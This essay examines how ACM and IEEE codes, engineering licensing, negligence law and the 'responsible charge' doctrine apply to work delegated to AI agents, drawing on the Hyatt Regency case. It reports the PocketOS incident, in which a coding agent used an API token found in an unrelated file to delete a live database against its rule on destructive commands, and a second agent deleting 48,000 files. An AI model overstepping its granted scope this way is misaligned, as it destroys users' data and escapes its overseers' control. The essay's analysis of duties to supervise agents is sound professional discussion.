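# Professional engineering codes and the duty of care when work is delegated to AI agents

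## Codes, licences and negligence: three sources of an engineer's duties

Engineers and software developers owe duties to the people their work affects. These duties come from professional societies' codes of ethics, the laws that license engineers and the law of negligence. All three developed around practitioners who did the work themselves, used tools or supervised other people. Practitioners now also hand whole tasks to AI agents. An agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. An accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, illustrates to whom each duty applies.

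### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, a coding agent made by the company Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. When it ran into a problem with login details, the agent searched for an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, but it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete a storage volume, which Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation. The live database and its backups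 were both on that volume, and they were deleted in nine seconds.

The most recent backup PocketOS could still reach was three months old. On Saturday morning people turned up at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but thirty hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

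Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making direct contact, and that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday. Railway had kept separate offsite copies in case of disaster. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

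The two companies agree on the sequence of events but describe the token differently. Crane wrote that all Railway tokens carry full powers and that nothing warned him of this. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens restricted to a single project or workspace, though he conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. On either account, the token could do far more than its job required. Abdelwahab also acknowledged that a deletion made through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while the same deletion sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to deletions sent by software.

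It is harder to establish why the agent sent the request. When Crane asked, it produced a text that he called a confession. The text stated that the agent had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. Futurism rightly cautioned that Crane's account leans heavily on this self-diagnosis and is therefore not wholly reliable. A model's later explanation is also generated text, and it may not match what caused the action. The request itself is much better evidence, because Railway received and published it.

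Another such accident followed. In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* that an agent running in Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### A society's code binds its members

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a society for computing researchers and professionals, and IEEE is the equivalent for electrical engineering and several related fields. Each has a code of ethics, which people become subject to mainly by joining.

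Under the enforcement procedure ACM had in 2022, a complainant normally had 180 days to report a suspected breach by a member. The chair of the society's ethics committee decided whether the member had broken the code and recommended a penalty, ranging from a letter of admonishment, through bans from conferences and publications, to expulsion. A member who disagreed could have a hearing before the society's council, where a sanction needed the votes of three quarters of all council members to take effect. ACM has since set up a committee to hear appeals, which a member must file within thirty days.

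According to IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line FAQ* (2021), a complaint may concern members, staff, or non-members who take part in the society's activities. The bylaws of IEEE (2022) provide for a hearing board and leave final action to the board of directors. The possible sanctions are expulsion, suspension, loss of membership grade or censure. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a five-year suspension for a breach of the code.

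Still, these complaint procedures are rarely used. An early-2023 article in Communications of the ACM put complaints under the ACM code at five to ten a year, of which two to five fell within its scope and came with enough evidence to investigate. It also states that ACM can act only on violations of its policies and cannot redress harm to individuals. A rental business that lost its Saturday bookings would get no compensation from a complaint to either society. If nobody at PocketOS belonged to either one, the business would ordinarily have no member to complain about.

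### A licence binds those who seal work

An engineering licence has more force because the state issues it. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) has 69 member licensing boards across the American states, the District of Columbia and four territories, according to its *2025 annual report* (2026). Licensed engineers have met education, examination and work experience requirements, and NCEES's *2025 Squared* (2026) describes them as obliged to work in a way that safeguards public health, safety and welfare.

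The licence matters most where the law requires a seal, the stamp or signature by which an engineer takes responsibility for a document such as a bridge plan. The engineer may seal only work done under his or her responsible charge, which roughly means direct control and personal supervision. A state board enforces these rules and can reprimand or fine an engineer, or suspend or revoke the licence, even if no harm has occurred. For an engineer whose living depends on sealing plans, revocation is a far heavier penalty than expulsion from a professional society.

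Most American engineers work without a licence, which is lawful under the industrial exemption. In most states, engineers who work on their employer's products or facilities need no licence, but those who offer engineering services to the public do. Some states limit the exemption to manufacturers or utilities, while others define it more broadly. The usual justification is that the company is responsible for the product and pays if it proves defective, so the public isn't relying on the individual engineer's credentials. The objection is that an exempt engineer has no seal to withhold when a manager wants to ship something unsafe. This objection also applies to some extent to AI agents, since a company can use one on its own systems without needing a licensed person's approval.

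Licensing might have become more common in software engineering. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) helped to develop a licensing exam for the field with two IEEE bodies and the Texas engineering board, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES first offered the exam in 2013 and dropped it after April 2019, having drawn 81 candidates over five sittings. According to IEEE-USA InSight, part of the problem was that candidates first had to pass a general exam in engineering fundamentals, for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background. By comparison, the United States had 494,542 licensed engineers across all branches in 2022, according to PDH-Pro's *How Many Engineers are Licensed in the United States*, a course vendor's page that relies on NCEES figures.

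A software engineer can still qualify for a licence through the computer engineering examination. But most software is written by people who hold no engineering licence, so a board has none to revoke. In many states, developers at a company like PocketOS would not need a licence to work on their employer's own product, even if the state counted that work as engineering.

### Negligence can bind anyone

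Negligence law applies to engineers whether or not they belong to a professional body or hold a licence. It is the part of civil law that lets a person harmed by someone else's carelessness sue for compensation. The injured party (the claimant) enforces it by bringing a case, a court decides, and the penalty is damages, a sum of money that depends on the loss. The claimant has to prove four things about the person or company sued (the defendant).

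- **Duty.** The defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people in the claimant's position.
- **Breach.** The defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, which is usually what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was the kind of harm that the breach made foreseeable.
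- **Harm.** The claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

If one of the rental businesses sued PocketOS for negligence, harm would be the easiest element to describe. The business lost a weekend to emergency manual work and perhaps lost some custom, though it might not be able to recover damages for either. The harm would have been far larger if Railway had held no offsite copies. The loss seems to have had several causes. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, a 48-hour delay would have given someone the chance to reverse it, and an independent backup would have spared the customers most of the damage. The law can treat more than one party's carelessness as a cause of the same loss. Most of the difficulty lies in proving breach, which depends on what a reasonable company would have done about the token, the backups and the agent. Duty is also uncertain, because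 courts have not settled whether a software developer owes the kind of duty that a doctor or a licensed engineer owes.

*AI and the Law*, an overview by the New York law firm Wilk Auslander that opens with the PocketOS case, describes courts as applying negligence, product liability and agency law to facts those doctrines were not designed for. Contracts also matter. PocketOS presumably had terms with its customers and with Railway and Cursor. Such terms can cap or exclude what one side owes the other, but they do not ordinarily bind anyone who never agreed to them.

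A licensed structural engineer who belongs to a professional society can face its ethics committee, a state board and a negligence lawsuit over the same careless work. A software founder with no licence or memberships can face only the last of these three.

### Using a tool, delegating to a person, delegating to an AI agent

These legal and ethical duties now have to be applied to work delegated to AI agents, an arrangement that differs somewhat from older ones. A program that calculates the load on a beam carries out a step the engineer has already chosen. If the result is wrong, either the engineer chose badly or the tool has a defect. An engineer who delegates a task also hands over the choice of steps. A lead developer who asks a junior colleague to fix a login fault does not dictate each command, but relies on the colleague to know what is out of bounds and to ask if the fix starts to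 look drastic. The colleague can be fired or taken to court, and so takes on some of the responsibility along with the task.

An AI agent receives the same freedom to choose steps but carries none of that responsibility. Nobody can sue software or strike it off a register, so any duties must rest on people and companies. Abdelwahab observed that in practice a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. In his experience, an agent may also miss the difference between a test system and a live one, and after a mistake it tends to carry on where a person would stop and ask for help. These are one engineer's impressions, not measurements, and his employer has an interest in how people see this accident. But the first two observations fit what happened at PocketOS rather well.

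A developer can use the same product as a tool or delegate work to it. Reading and approving each command before the agent runs it is close to using a tool, while entering a goal and leaving the agent unattended is delegation.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, regards AI agents as tools. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, quotes him objecting to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and arguing that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. His argument covers an agent that carries out a bad order, but as far as anyone has shown, nobody ordered what the agent did at PocketOS. Brinsa's own point, that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access, is more useful here. Nobody had deliberately given the agent the token, but it could use the token because it could read the file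 that contained it. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can cope with many mistakes by agents and expects harder questions where delegation turns into loss of control.

The word "agent" causes some confusion because it also has a legal meaning. In law, an agent is a person or firm that acts on behalf of another, the principal. A legal agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and can often commit the principal to a contract. An AI agent is not a legal agent, because software has no legal personality and cannot owe duties to anyone. Calling software an agent therefore does not determine who must pay when it deletes a database.

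Several parties could be held responsible for the deletion at PocketOS. The developers, Anthropic and Cursor, built the model and the coding agent. The deployer, PocketOS, put the agent to work, and a practitioner there set it the task. Railway built the interface that deleted a volume on request. None of them could have done much during the nine seconds. Their opportunities to act came earlier, when Crane created the token, when someone left it in a readable file, when PocketOS relied on backups stored beside the data, and when Railway gave its dashboard an undo period that its API lacked.

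## What the ACM and IEEE codes ask of people who rely on automated tools

Three codes of ethics bear on decisions like those PocketOS made about tokens, backups and permissions. ACM adopted its current Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct in June 2018. IEEE revised its Code of Ethics in June 2020, according to the copy Idaho State University gives its students, and does not seem to have revised it since. The Software Engineering Code, written by a joint task force of ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, dates from 1999, and ACM still lists it among its policies.

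All three codes address more people than the societies can discipline. ACM (2018) wrote its code for computing professionals in a broad sense, including "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way". An article in Communications of the ACM, published while the code was in draft, explained that every principle applies to professionals whether or not they belong to ACM, apart from a short final section on compliance. The Software Engineering Code covers anyone who claims or hopes to be a software engineer. A founder like Crane is therefore part of the intended audience, even if neither society has any power over him.

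### What the clauses require

Principle 1.2 of the ACM Code, on avoiding harm, includes "unjustified destruction or disclosure of information" among its examples. The loss of a rental business's bookings fits that description. A well-intentioned action that carries out an assigned task can still do harm, and those responsible must then undo or reduce it as far as they can. Crane spent his Saturday doing roughly this. Before acting, professionals should think carefully about everyone a decision could affect, and should follow generally accepted best practices unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to.

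Principle 2.5, on evaluating systems and their risks, comes closest to addressing AI agents. It calls for "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, professionals must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". The drafters explained in an article on the third draft, Communications of the ACM's *ACM Code of Ethics*, that they had self-modifying systems in mind. The model inside a coding agent does not usually change while it works, but the vendor replaces it from time to time, and the deployer keeps connecting the agent to new files, credentials and systems. Each of these changes affects the risk, so it seems fair to count them as the system evolving in use.

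Two principles cover competence. Under principle 2.2, professionals should maintain their technical knowledge and their awareness of the social context in which people will use their work. Under principle 2.6, they must judge whether an assignment is feasible, advisable and within their competence, and tell the employer or client if they lack the expertise. The employer or client can then give them time to acquire it, find someone else, or drop the assignment.

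AI agents make principle 2.6 somewhat harder to apply. A developer who has never migrated a live database can now ask an agent to do it, and the agent may well succeed. But the developer still lacks the expertise and would struggle to recognise a dangerous step. An agent probably does not count as "someone else who has the required expertise", because the principle is about professionals who can judge and disclose the limits of their competence. An ACM case study lends some support to this reading. In it, a medical researcher called Quinn builds a tool to link anonymised data sets, and the analysis concludes that Quinn should not have developed it without training in anonymisation.

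Principle 3.7 applies to systems that become part of the infrastructure of society. Leaders of the organisations that develop these systems must monitor how much society depends on them. Where appropriate standards of care do not exist, computing professionals must ensure that somebody develops them. PocketOS's booking software is probably too small to qualify, but coding agents that a large part of the software industry relies on are much more likely to. Nobody has yet settled a standard of care for supervising those agents.

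Under the much shorter IEEE code, members agree to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment, and to acknowledge and correct errors. The code's only reference to AI is a commitment to improve understanding of what "intelligent systems" can do and what they mean for society. A clause dating from the code's 1990 wording lets members take on technical tasks for others only if training or experience qualifies them, or after they fully disclose their limitations. An engineer who plans to rely on an agent for work he or she could not check would have to tell the client.

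The Software Engineering Code, available online as the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, is the oldest of the three but gives the most guidance on checking work. Clause 1.03 bars engineers from approving software without a "well-founded belief" that it does what its specifications require, has passed suitable tests and is safe. Clause 3.10 requires adequate testing, debugging and review of the software they work on. Clause 4.02 allows them to endorse only documents that they agree with and that were either prepared under their supervision or are within their competence.

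A developer who approves an agent's code because the agent reported that all tests passed may be right, but the belief is not very well-founded, because it relies on a report from the system whose work is in question. Running the tests independently gives the belief a better foundation, as does reading the code, provided the developer understands it. Clause 4.02 is weaker than it first looks, because it accepts either supervision or competence. On a literal reading, an engineer could endorse a document outside his or her competence after supervising its preparation. That makes some sense when a qualified specialist prepared the document and shares responsibility for it, but much less when software prepared it.

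### From the clauses to a duty to supervise

None of these clauses mentions supervising an AI agent, but together they support an argument for a duty to do so:

1. Engineers take full responsibility for their own work, and for detecting and correcting errors in the software they work on (Software Engineering Code, clauses 1.01 and 6.08).
2. They may approve software only with a well-founded belief that it is safe, and they must ensure that it gets adequate testing and review (clauses 1.03 and 3.10).
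3. An AI agent is a machine learning system whose risks on a new task nobody can reliably predict. Anyone who deploys one must therefore keep reassessing those risks, or not deploy it (ACM Code, principle 2.5).
4. Nobody can reassess an agent's risks, or form a well-founded belief about its work, without either observing what it does or restricting what it can do.
5. So a practitioner who gives a task to an AI agent must observe it, restrict it or both, to a degree that matches the harm it could do.

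The fourth premise is a factual claim that appears in none of the codes. It allows for restriction as well as observation because a developer can reasonably leave an agent unwatched if it works on a disposable copy of a system and cannot get out of it. The staging environment at PocketOS seemed to meet that condition, but it failed to contain the agent because a file the agent could access held a token for the live system.

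The third premise may weaken over time. Agents now finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A deployer who has watched one agent perform the same narrow task thousands of times can predict its behaviour fairly well, and Principle 2.5 would then require less frequent reassessment. A new model, tool or credential would make the agent's behaviour uncertain again.

The codes are least clear about how much checking they require. Principle 2.5 requires "frequent" reassessment, which could mean before every command or once a quarter. Clause 3.10 requires "adequate" review. Seven of the eight principles of the Software Engineering Code also begin by qualifying engineers' obligations with "as appropriate". The drafters intended these words to leave room for judgement, but a developer cannot tell from them whether to read each line of an agent's code.

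### No clause covers delegation to a machine

The argument also depends on applying clauses about an engineer's work, and about systems an engineer evaluates, to tasks an engineer hands to software. An engineer might object that the agent's work is not "their own work" under clause 1.01. On this view, an agent resembles a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Developers do not inspect a compiler's output, and nobody calls them unethical for it. The engineer might add that the vendor's engineers evaluated the product and that customers are entitled to rely on their evaluation.

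For code that an agent writes and a developer approves, this reply fails. Clause 1.03 attaches to the act of approving software, and it makes no difference who or what wrote it. The compiler comparison is also weak, since a compiler carries out a translation that the developer has chosen, while an agent chooses its own steps. (Engineers in safety-critical fields don't simply take a compiler on trust either.)

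The reply is stronger when applied to an agent's actions. Nobody at PocketOS approved any software before the deletion. The agent sent a request and Railway's system carried it out, so clause 1.03 did not apply. Principle 2.8 of the ACM Code has the same gap. It bars professionals from accessing another's system or data without a reasonable belief that the owner would authorise it. A contractor who found Railway's token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume would have had to justify this under that principle. But the principle governs what professionals do, and no professional decided to use the token.

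That leaves principles 1.2 and 2.5, and the question of whether a developer who starts a coding agent has "deployed" a machine learning system. ACM's worked example is about the makers of Blocker Plus, a fictional web filter for schools and libraries that learns from its users' feedback. Activist groups appear to have exploited this to make it block pages about gay marriage, vaccination and climate change. ACM faults the company for deploying the technique without enough protection against misuse. The case study doesn't cover what a library that installed the filter should have checked, though PocketOS, like such a library, was using a system someone else had built.

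The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society for AI researchers, has adapted the ACM Code in a way that narrows this gap slightly. Its version keeps the wording of principles 2.5 and 2.6 but applies it to "AI professionals", including anyone who uses AI technology in an impactful way. A developer who runs an agent on a company's systems plausibly belongs to that group, but the AAAI code still has no clause on delegation.

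The best evidence for extending the clauses to AI agents comes from the ACM Code's drafters. Commenters on the first draft asked for explicit guidance on AI, but the task force declined, arguing in Communications of the ACM that the right conduct for a particular technology is "derivable from the general principles of the Code". For example, it said principle 2.5 obliges people working in AI to analyse in advance what self-mutating code might do. The code does not mention agents because the task force chose to write general principles, so it would be odd to read the omission as permission to leave agents unsupervised. ACM's US Technology Policy Committee takes a similar position in a policy statement. It recommends that policymakers hold institutions using automated analysis to the standards that apply where people have traditionally made the decisions, and describes its principles as consistent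 with the ACM Code.

The codes' provisions on managing people also suggest how engineers should delegate to AI agents. Clause 5.04 of the Software Engineering Code requires managers to take account of a person's education and experience before assigning work. Principle 3.4 of the ACM Code condemns processes that negligently break its other principles or tend to enable others to break them. By analogy, a manager who must consider whether a junior developer is ready for a task should probably ask the same about an agent. A critic can reject this analogy, but would then have to defend the view that an engineer owes the public less care when delegating to a machine that can bear no responsibility itself.

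On balance, the codes support a duty to supervise agents, but the support is stronger for software that a practitioner approves than for actions an agent takes by itself.

### Policy briefs and amendments

Separately from its code, ACM's Technology Policy Council issued a TechBrief on AI-assisted coding in April 2026 and another on agentic AI in June. TechBriefs are short technical bulletins that ACM says are meant primarily to inform readers, not to advocate specific policies.

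ACM's Technology Policy Council cannot amend the ACM Code by issuing a TechBrief. ACM's council adopted the code after the task force had published three drafts and consulted members on them. IEEE is similarly formal, and the conditions it printed with an earlier version of its code include three months' notice of any proposed change and a chance for the society's major boards to discuss it. Ignoring a TechBrief would not by itself break either code.

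A brief can still affect what the codes require in practice. The 2018 task force expected supporting materials to explain how its principles apply to new technologies, because such materials are far easier to change than the code. It had case studies from the ethics committee in mind, but a brief from another part of ACM could serve a similar purpose. Principle 1.2 refers to generally accepted best practices, and principle 2.2 to up-to-date competence. A professional who used coding agents every day but had read nothing about their known failures would have trouble claiming to meet either standard. However, one society's brief is only modest evidence of what the profession accepts, especially while practice is changing so fast.

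### Enforcement

Expulsion is the heaviest penalty ACM or IEEE can impose, and complaints under the ACM Code are rare, at five to ten a year. Communications of the ACM reported that ACM's publications board, which handles matters such as plagiarism, received about 100 complaints a year, and that there were 10 to 15 harassment complaints a year. ACM's members appear to use its complaint procedures mostly for conduct within the research community.

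SIGCHI, ACM's group for human-computer interaction, warns that sanctions against members may include loss of a senior membership grade, exclusion from awards, and bans from events and volunteer posts, some of them for life. These sanctions matter a great deal to an academic, but a developer who never attends a conference would hardly notice them. None of them stops anyone from writing software or running an agent.

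ACM's complaint procedure in 2022 was also poorly suited to accidents involving AI agents. At a hearing, the council had to decide whether the member had more likely than not broken the code, and then consider whether the violation showed "lack of integrity or other reasonable cause for remedial action". Leaving a powerful token in a readable file is careless but does not suggest dishonesty. ACM could also decline or defer a complaint about a matter already before the courts, and a serious accident might well lead to a court case.

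Confidentiality may be the larger problem. ACM kept the record of a hearing private, although it could announce the result to its members. In 2021, IEEE overhauled its process and set up a single place for confidential and even anonymous reports about members and non-members (The Institute, 2021). Confidentiality protects people whom the societies later clear, but it also keeps published decisions from accumulating, so a practitioner cannot look up how an ethics committee has applied "extraordinary care" to a real case. Courts routinely publish such decisions, and state licensing boards often do too.

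### Whether reading a code changes decisions

If the societies rarely punish anyone, the codes have to work mainly by persuasion. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the ACM code does this, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. The professionals all had at least five years' experience.

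Each participant imagined being a lead developer who had just joined a fictional company. About half, chosen at random (29 students and 49 professionals), learned that the ACM Code was central to the company's culture, saw a short version of it and got a link to the full text. The others (34 students and 56 professionals) learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read eleven short scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers based most of the scenarios on dilemmas that programmers had posted to an online forum, and took the rest from an earlier study of business students. In pilot tests, they favoured scenarios on which people disagreed, because a code can't make much difference to an easy choice.

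The code had no statistically significant effect on students' or professionals' responses to any of the eleven scenarios. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat pollution tests. In that scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 in the control group. The results were the same after excluding the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the page introducing the company.

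The study has limits, several of which McNamara and colleagues point out. It measured what people intended to do, not what they did. Participants could choose only between two options and "unsure", which left out most of what a real developer could try, such as raising the matter with a manager. The samples were small. By a rough calculation, a comparison between groups of about 50 would reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more, and correcting for eleven scenarios increases that minimum. A code that changed the answers of one developer in ten would have gone unnoticed. The control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the ACM Code with a general appeal to ethics.

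Even so, the result fits some earlier work. The study reworked a 1998 experiment by Cleek and Leonard, which found that corporate codes had no significant effect on business students. Several studies in other fields did find fewer unethical choices where a code was present. In computing, Harrington found in 1996 that codes did little to stop employees from misusing computers, and that people's tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect. That finding is a little worrying for work with AI agents, because practitioners can also blame the agent.

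One result in the 2018 experiment was more encouraging. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had chosen to write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. McNamara and colleagues suggest, cautiously, that linking decisions to notorious cases may influence developers more than a code does. The researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. But if the suggestion is right, reading about the nine-second incident at PocketOS might improve developers' supervision of agents more than rereading principle 2.5 would.

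Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, told NC State (2018) that ACM's effort to keep its code up to date was admirable, and that the question was now what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour. Defenders of codes reply that a code is meant to work earlier and less directly, through what universities teach and what employers write into their rules, rather than through a few minutes' reading before a decision. An article in Communications of the ACM lists teaching, decision support, public judgement of professionals and help with legal issues among the uses of the 1992 version. ACM suggests that companies consult the current code when setting or revising their policies. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* reports that one young programmer responded to it by saying "Now I know what to tell my boss" if a similar request came again.

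The experiment cannot refute this reply, because if training had already shaped the participants, it would have shaped both groups, and showing one group the code again would add little. But the experiment gives some reason to doubt how far that training reaches. Only 51 of the 105 professionals had heard of ACM before the study, and 39 knew that it had a code. The evidence for indirect influence is also thin, and much of it comes from ACM. ACM (2018) announced that technology companies around the world had adopted the code, but did not say how many.

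Employers' rules are probably the most promising way to apply the codes to AI agents, because an employer can be as specific as it likes. A company could turn principle 2.5 into a rule that someone must review an agent's credentials whenever the model or its tools change. An employee who broke the rule could be fired, which would matter far more to most developers than a letter of admonishment from ACM. The codes can also have an effect in court, where expert witnesses can cite them as evidence of what careful professionals do, even when the defendant belongs to no professional society.

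## Responsible charge: what a licensed engineer must control

The ACM and IEEE codes leave practitioners to judge how closely to check work they did not do. Engineering licence law is more specific. Licensing boards, courts and NSPE have spent decades deciding what an engineer must do to be in responsible charge of work before sealing it. The requirement binds few software developers, but it is probably the most detailed standard engineers have for supervising others' work, so it is a useful guide to supervising AI agents.

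### What the rule requires

The model law that NCEES publishes as a template for the states defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. NSPE's position statement *Responsible Charge* adds that the engineer must be actively engaged from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or direct and control the others who make them. An engineer who reviews drawings only after someone else has prepared them, and took no part in developing the design, does not meet NSPE's definition. As the definition is worded, a more careful review would not change that.

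North Carolina's rule 56.0701(d) breaks the idea down into duties. Tripp (2024), in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, explained the current version, which took effect in May 2024, as counsel to the state's licensing board. Licensees must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. They must also:

- have the authority to change, reject or approve the work, and use it throughout the work's development as well as at the end;
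- know personally what the work covers, what it needs and what its limits are;
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show that they understand them;
- accept full responsibility.

If the board doubts that an engineer was in responsible charge, the engineer has to prove it. Engineers must keep the calculations, drawings and other records needed to do so. Until 2024, North Carolina's engineers could exercise responsible charge only over their own employees, but an amendment now lets them exercise it over subcontractors and other outsiders too. Although the amendment was about people, the rule now depends on how much control the engineer has rather than on who employs the person doing the work.

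### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The best-known American case on an engineer's responsibility for other people's work followed a disaster. On the evening of 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, which had been open for about a year. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186. (Federal investigators, who reported the following May, counted 113 dead.)

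The second- and fourth-floor walkways hung from the atrium roof, one directly above the other. G.C.E. International, an engineering company, had taken on all of the hotel's structural engineering. Its president, Jack Gillum, put his seal on the structural drawings, and his employee Daniel Duncan ran the project from day to day. Havens Steel Company made the steelwork.

In the original design, six steel rods ran down from the roof, through the fourth-floor walkway and on to the second-floor one. Each walkway would rest on nuts screwed onto the rods. The joints between the rods and walkways needed an engineer's calculations, because if one failed the whole walkway would come down. A structural engineer could have the steel fabricator design such joints if the drawings made this clear. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design them. But his drawings left out the loads and made the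 joints look finished, and Havens assumed that he had already designed them. The engineer and lawyer Rechtien pointed out in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (2014) that, as a result, neither of them designed the joints.

Havens then ran into fabrication problems and proposed using two sets of rods. One set would hold up the fourth-floor walkway, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. In the original design, both walkways hung from the same rods, so if each walkway puts a load *P* on a joint, a fourth-floor joint carries only *P*. In the new design, that joint carries 2*P* because it also supports the second-floor walkway.

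The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) concluded that the original joints would have had about 60 percent of the strength expected under the city's building code, and that the changed joints had 31 percent. The original design therefore did not meet the code, though it would have held the people on the walkways that evening. As built, the walkways could carry little more than their own weight.

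The engineers had several chances to discover this. A technician at G.C.E. asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one set to two, and Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He assured an architect that the new arrangement was sound, though he had not done the necessary calculations. Havens sent in its shop drawings, the plans for making the steelwork. G.C.E.'s own procedures called for a detailed check of joints like these, but nobody made one, and Duncan and Gillum approved the drawings.

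The last chance came during construction, when the atrium roof collapsed because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. an additional fee to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. But the engineers checked only the steel in the atrium roof, and still reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

### Why the engineers could not pass on their responsibility

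Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in 1984, and a state commission heard evidence for 27 days. The commission found Duncan and Gillum guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as conscious indifference to a professional duty, and the board revoked both men's licences and the company's. Judge Smith (1988) upheld the revocations for the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*. He reversed only the finding about Gillum's conduct in the atrium review, because the board's complaint had not included that conduct.

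Gillum mainly argued that Havens's employees had prepared the shop drawings, and that he could not accept responsibility for their work because he had no direction or authority over them. He and Duncan added that structural engineers customarily relied on fabricators to design some connections.

People are not usually held responsible for what they cannot control, so this argument has some merit. Smith rejected it because the Missouri statute made an engineer who sealed any plan for a project responsible for the whole engineering project, unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents. Gillum had attached none. Professional custom did not help him either, because it cannot override a statute.

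The court also considered the legislature's intent. Missouri did not require a fabricator's employees to hold an engineering licence, so if a licensed engineer could hand them both an engineering decision and responsibility for it, nobody would answer to the board for that decision. Smith thought it "inconceivable" that the legislature had meant this. The reasoning applies at least as strongly to AI agents, because software cannot get a licence or lose one, as a fabricator's employee in principle could.

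Under the judgment, the engineer's duty is non-delegable, but engineers may still give the work to someone else. The court held that Duncan was responsible for the connections whether or not he designed them himself, so he could have let Havens design them and then checked the result. By the same logic, Missouri's law at the time would not have stopped an engineer from giving design work to an AI agent, but the engineer would have been responsible for the agent's mistakes as if they were his own.

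Under the judgment, the level of care an engineer owes is also "directly proportional to the potential for harm arising from his design", so a quick check that is adequate for a garden shed may be gross negligence for a walkway above a hotel lobby. The board did not have to show that the engineers' failures had caused the collapse, because the engineers were open to discipline as soon as their defective design went into the building. An engineer who seals an agent's plans without checking them could likewise lose a licence even if the building never fails.

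*Duncan* is one state appeal court's decision about one statute, although Smith cited cases from five other states to show that they also attach such responsibility to a seal. It is also a disciplinary case, so it does not determine what an engineer owes the victims in negligence.

### From computer-aided drafting to AI

*Duncan* makes clear who answers for sealed work but gives less guidance on how closely the engineer must direct it. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has addressed that question in opinions on real and hypothetical cases. The board has no power over licences, and its opinions are advisory.

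In Case 86-2, the first in the series, the chief engineer of a large firm sealed his staff's plans without reviewing them in detail, because there were too many projects and he trusted the people he had hired. The board called this unethical. It read "direction and control" in NSPE's code so literally that the chief engineer would have had to do all the work himself. Many engineers objected that hardly anyone practised that way.

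The board relaxed its position in Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, its first opinion on computerised design. It found that engineers could ethically seal plans made with computer-assisted drafting and design software, whether they had used the software themselves or directed others who did, as long as they checked the plans "in some detail". It revised Case 86-2 to match, reasoning that a code of ethics should reflect reasonable practice and not impose an impossible standard. But it also warned that engineers who had come to trust a system might adopt a solution they had neither prepared nor fully understood. This warning applies more to AI agents than it did to the drafting software of 1990.

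Case 98-3, NSPE's *Use of CD-ROM for Highway Design* (1998), was about competence. A chemical engineer bought a CD-ROM advertised as making the design of any construction project a matter of pointing and clicking, and began to offer design and construction services, in which he had no experience. The board found this unethical and compared it to getting a certificate from a diploma mill. The engineer could not have told a good design from a bad one, and that objection is not much weaker when the tool is an AI agent, even though an agent is a far better designer than a 1998 CD-ROM.

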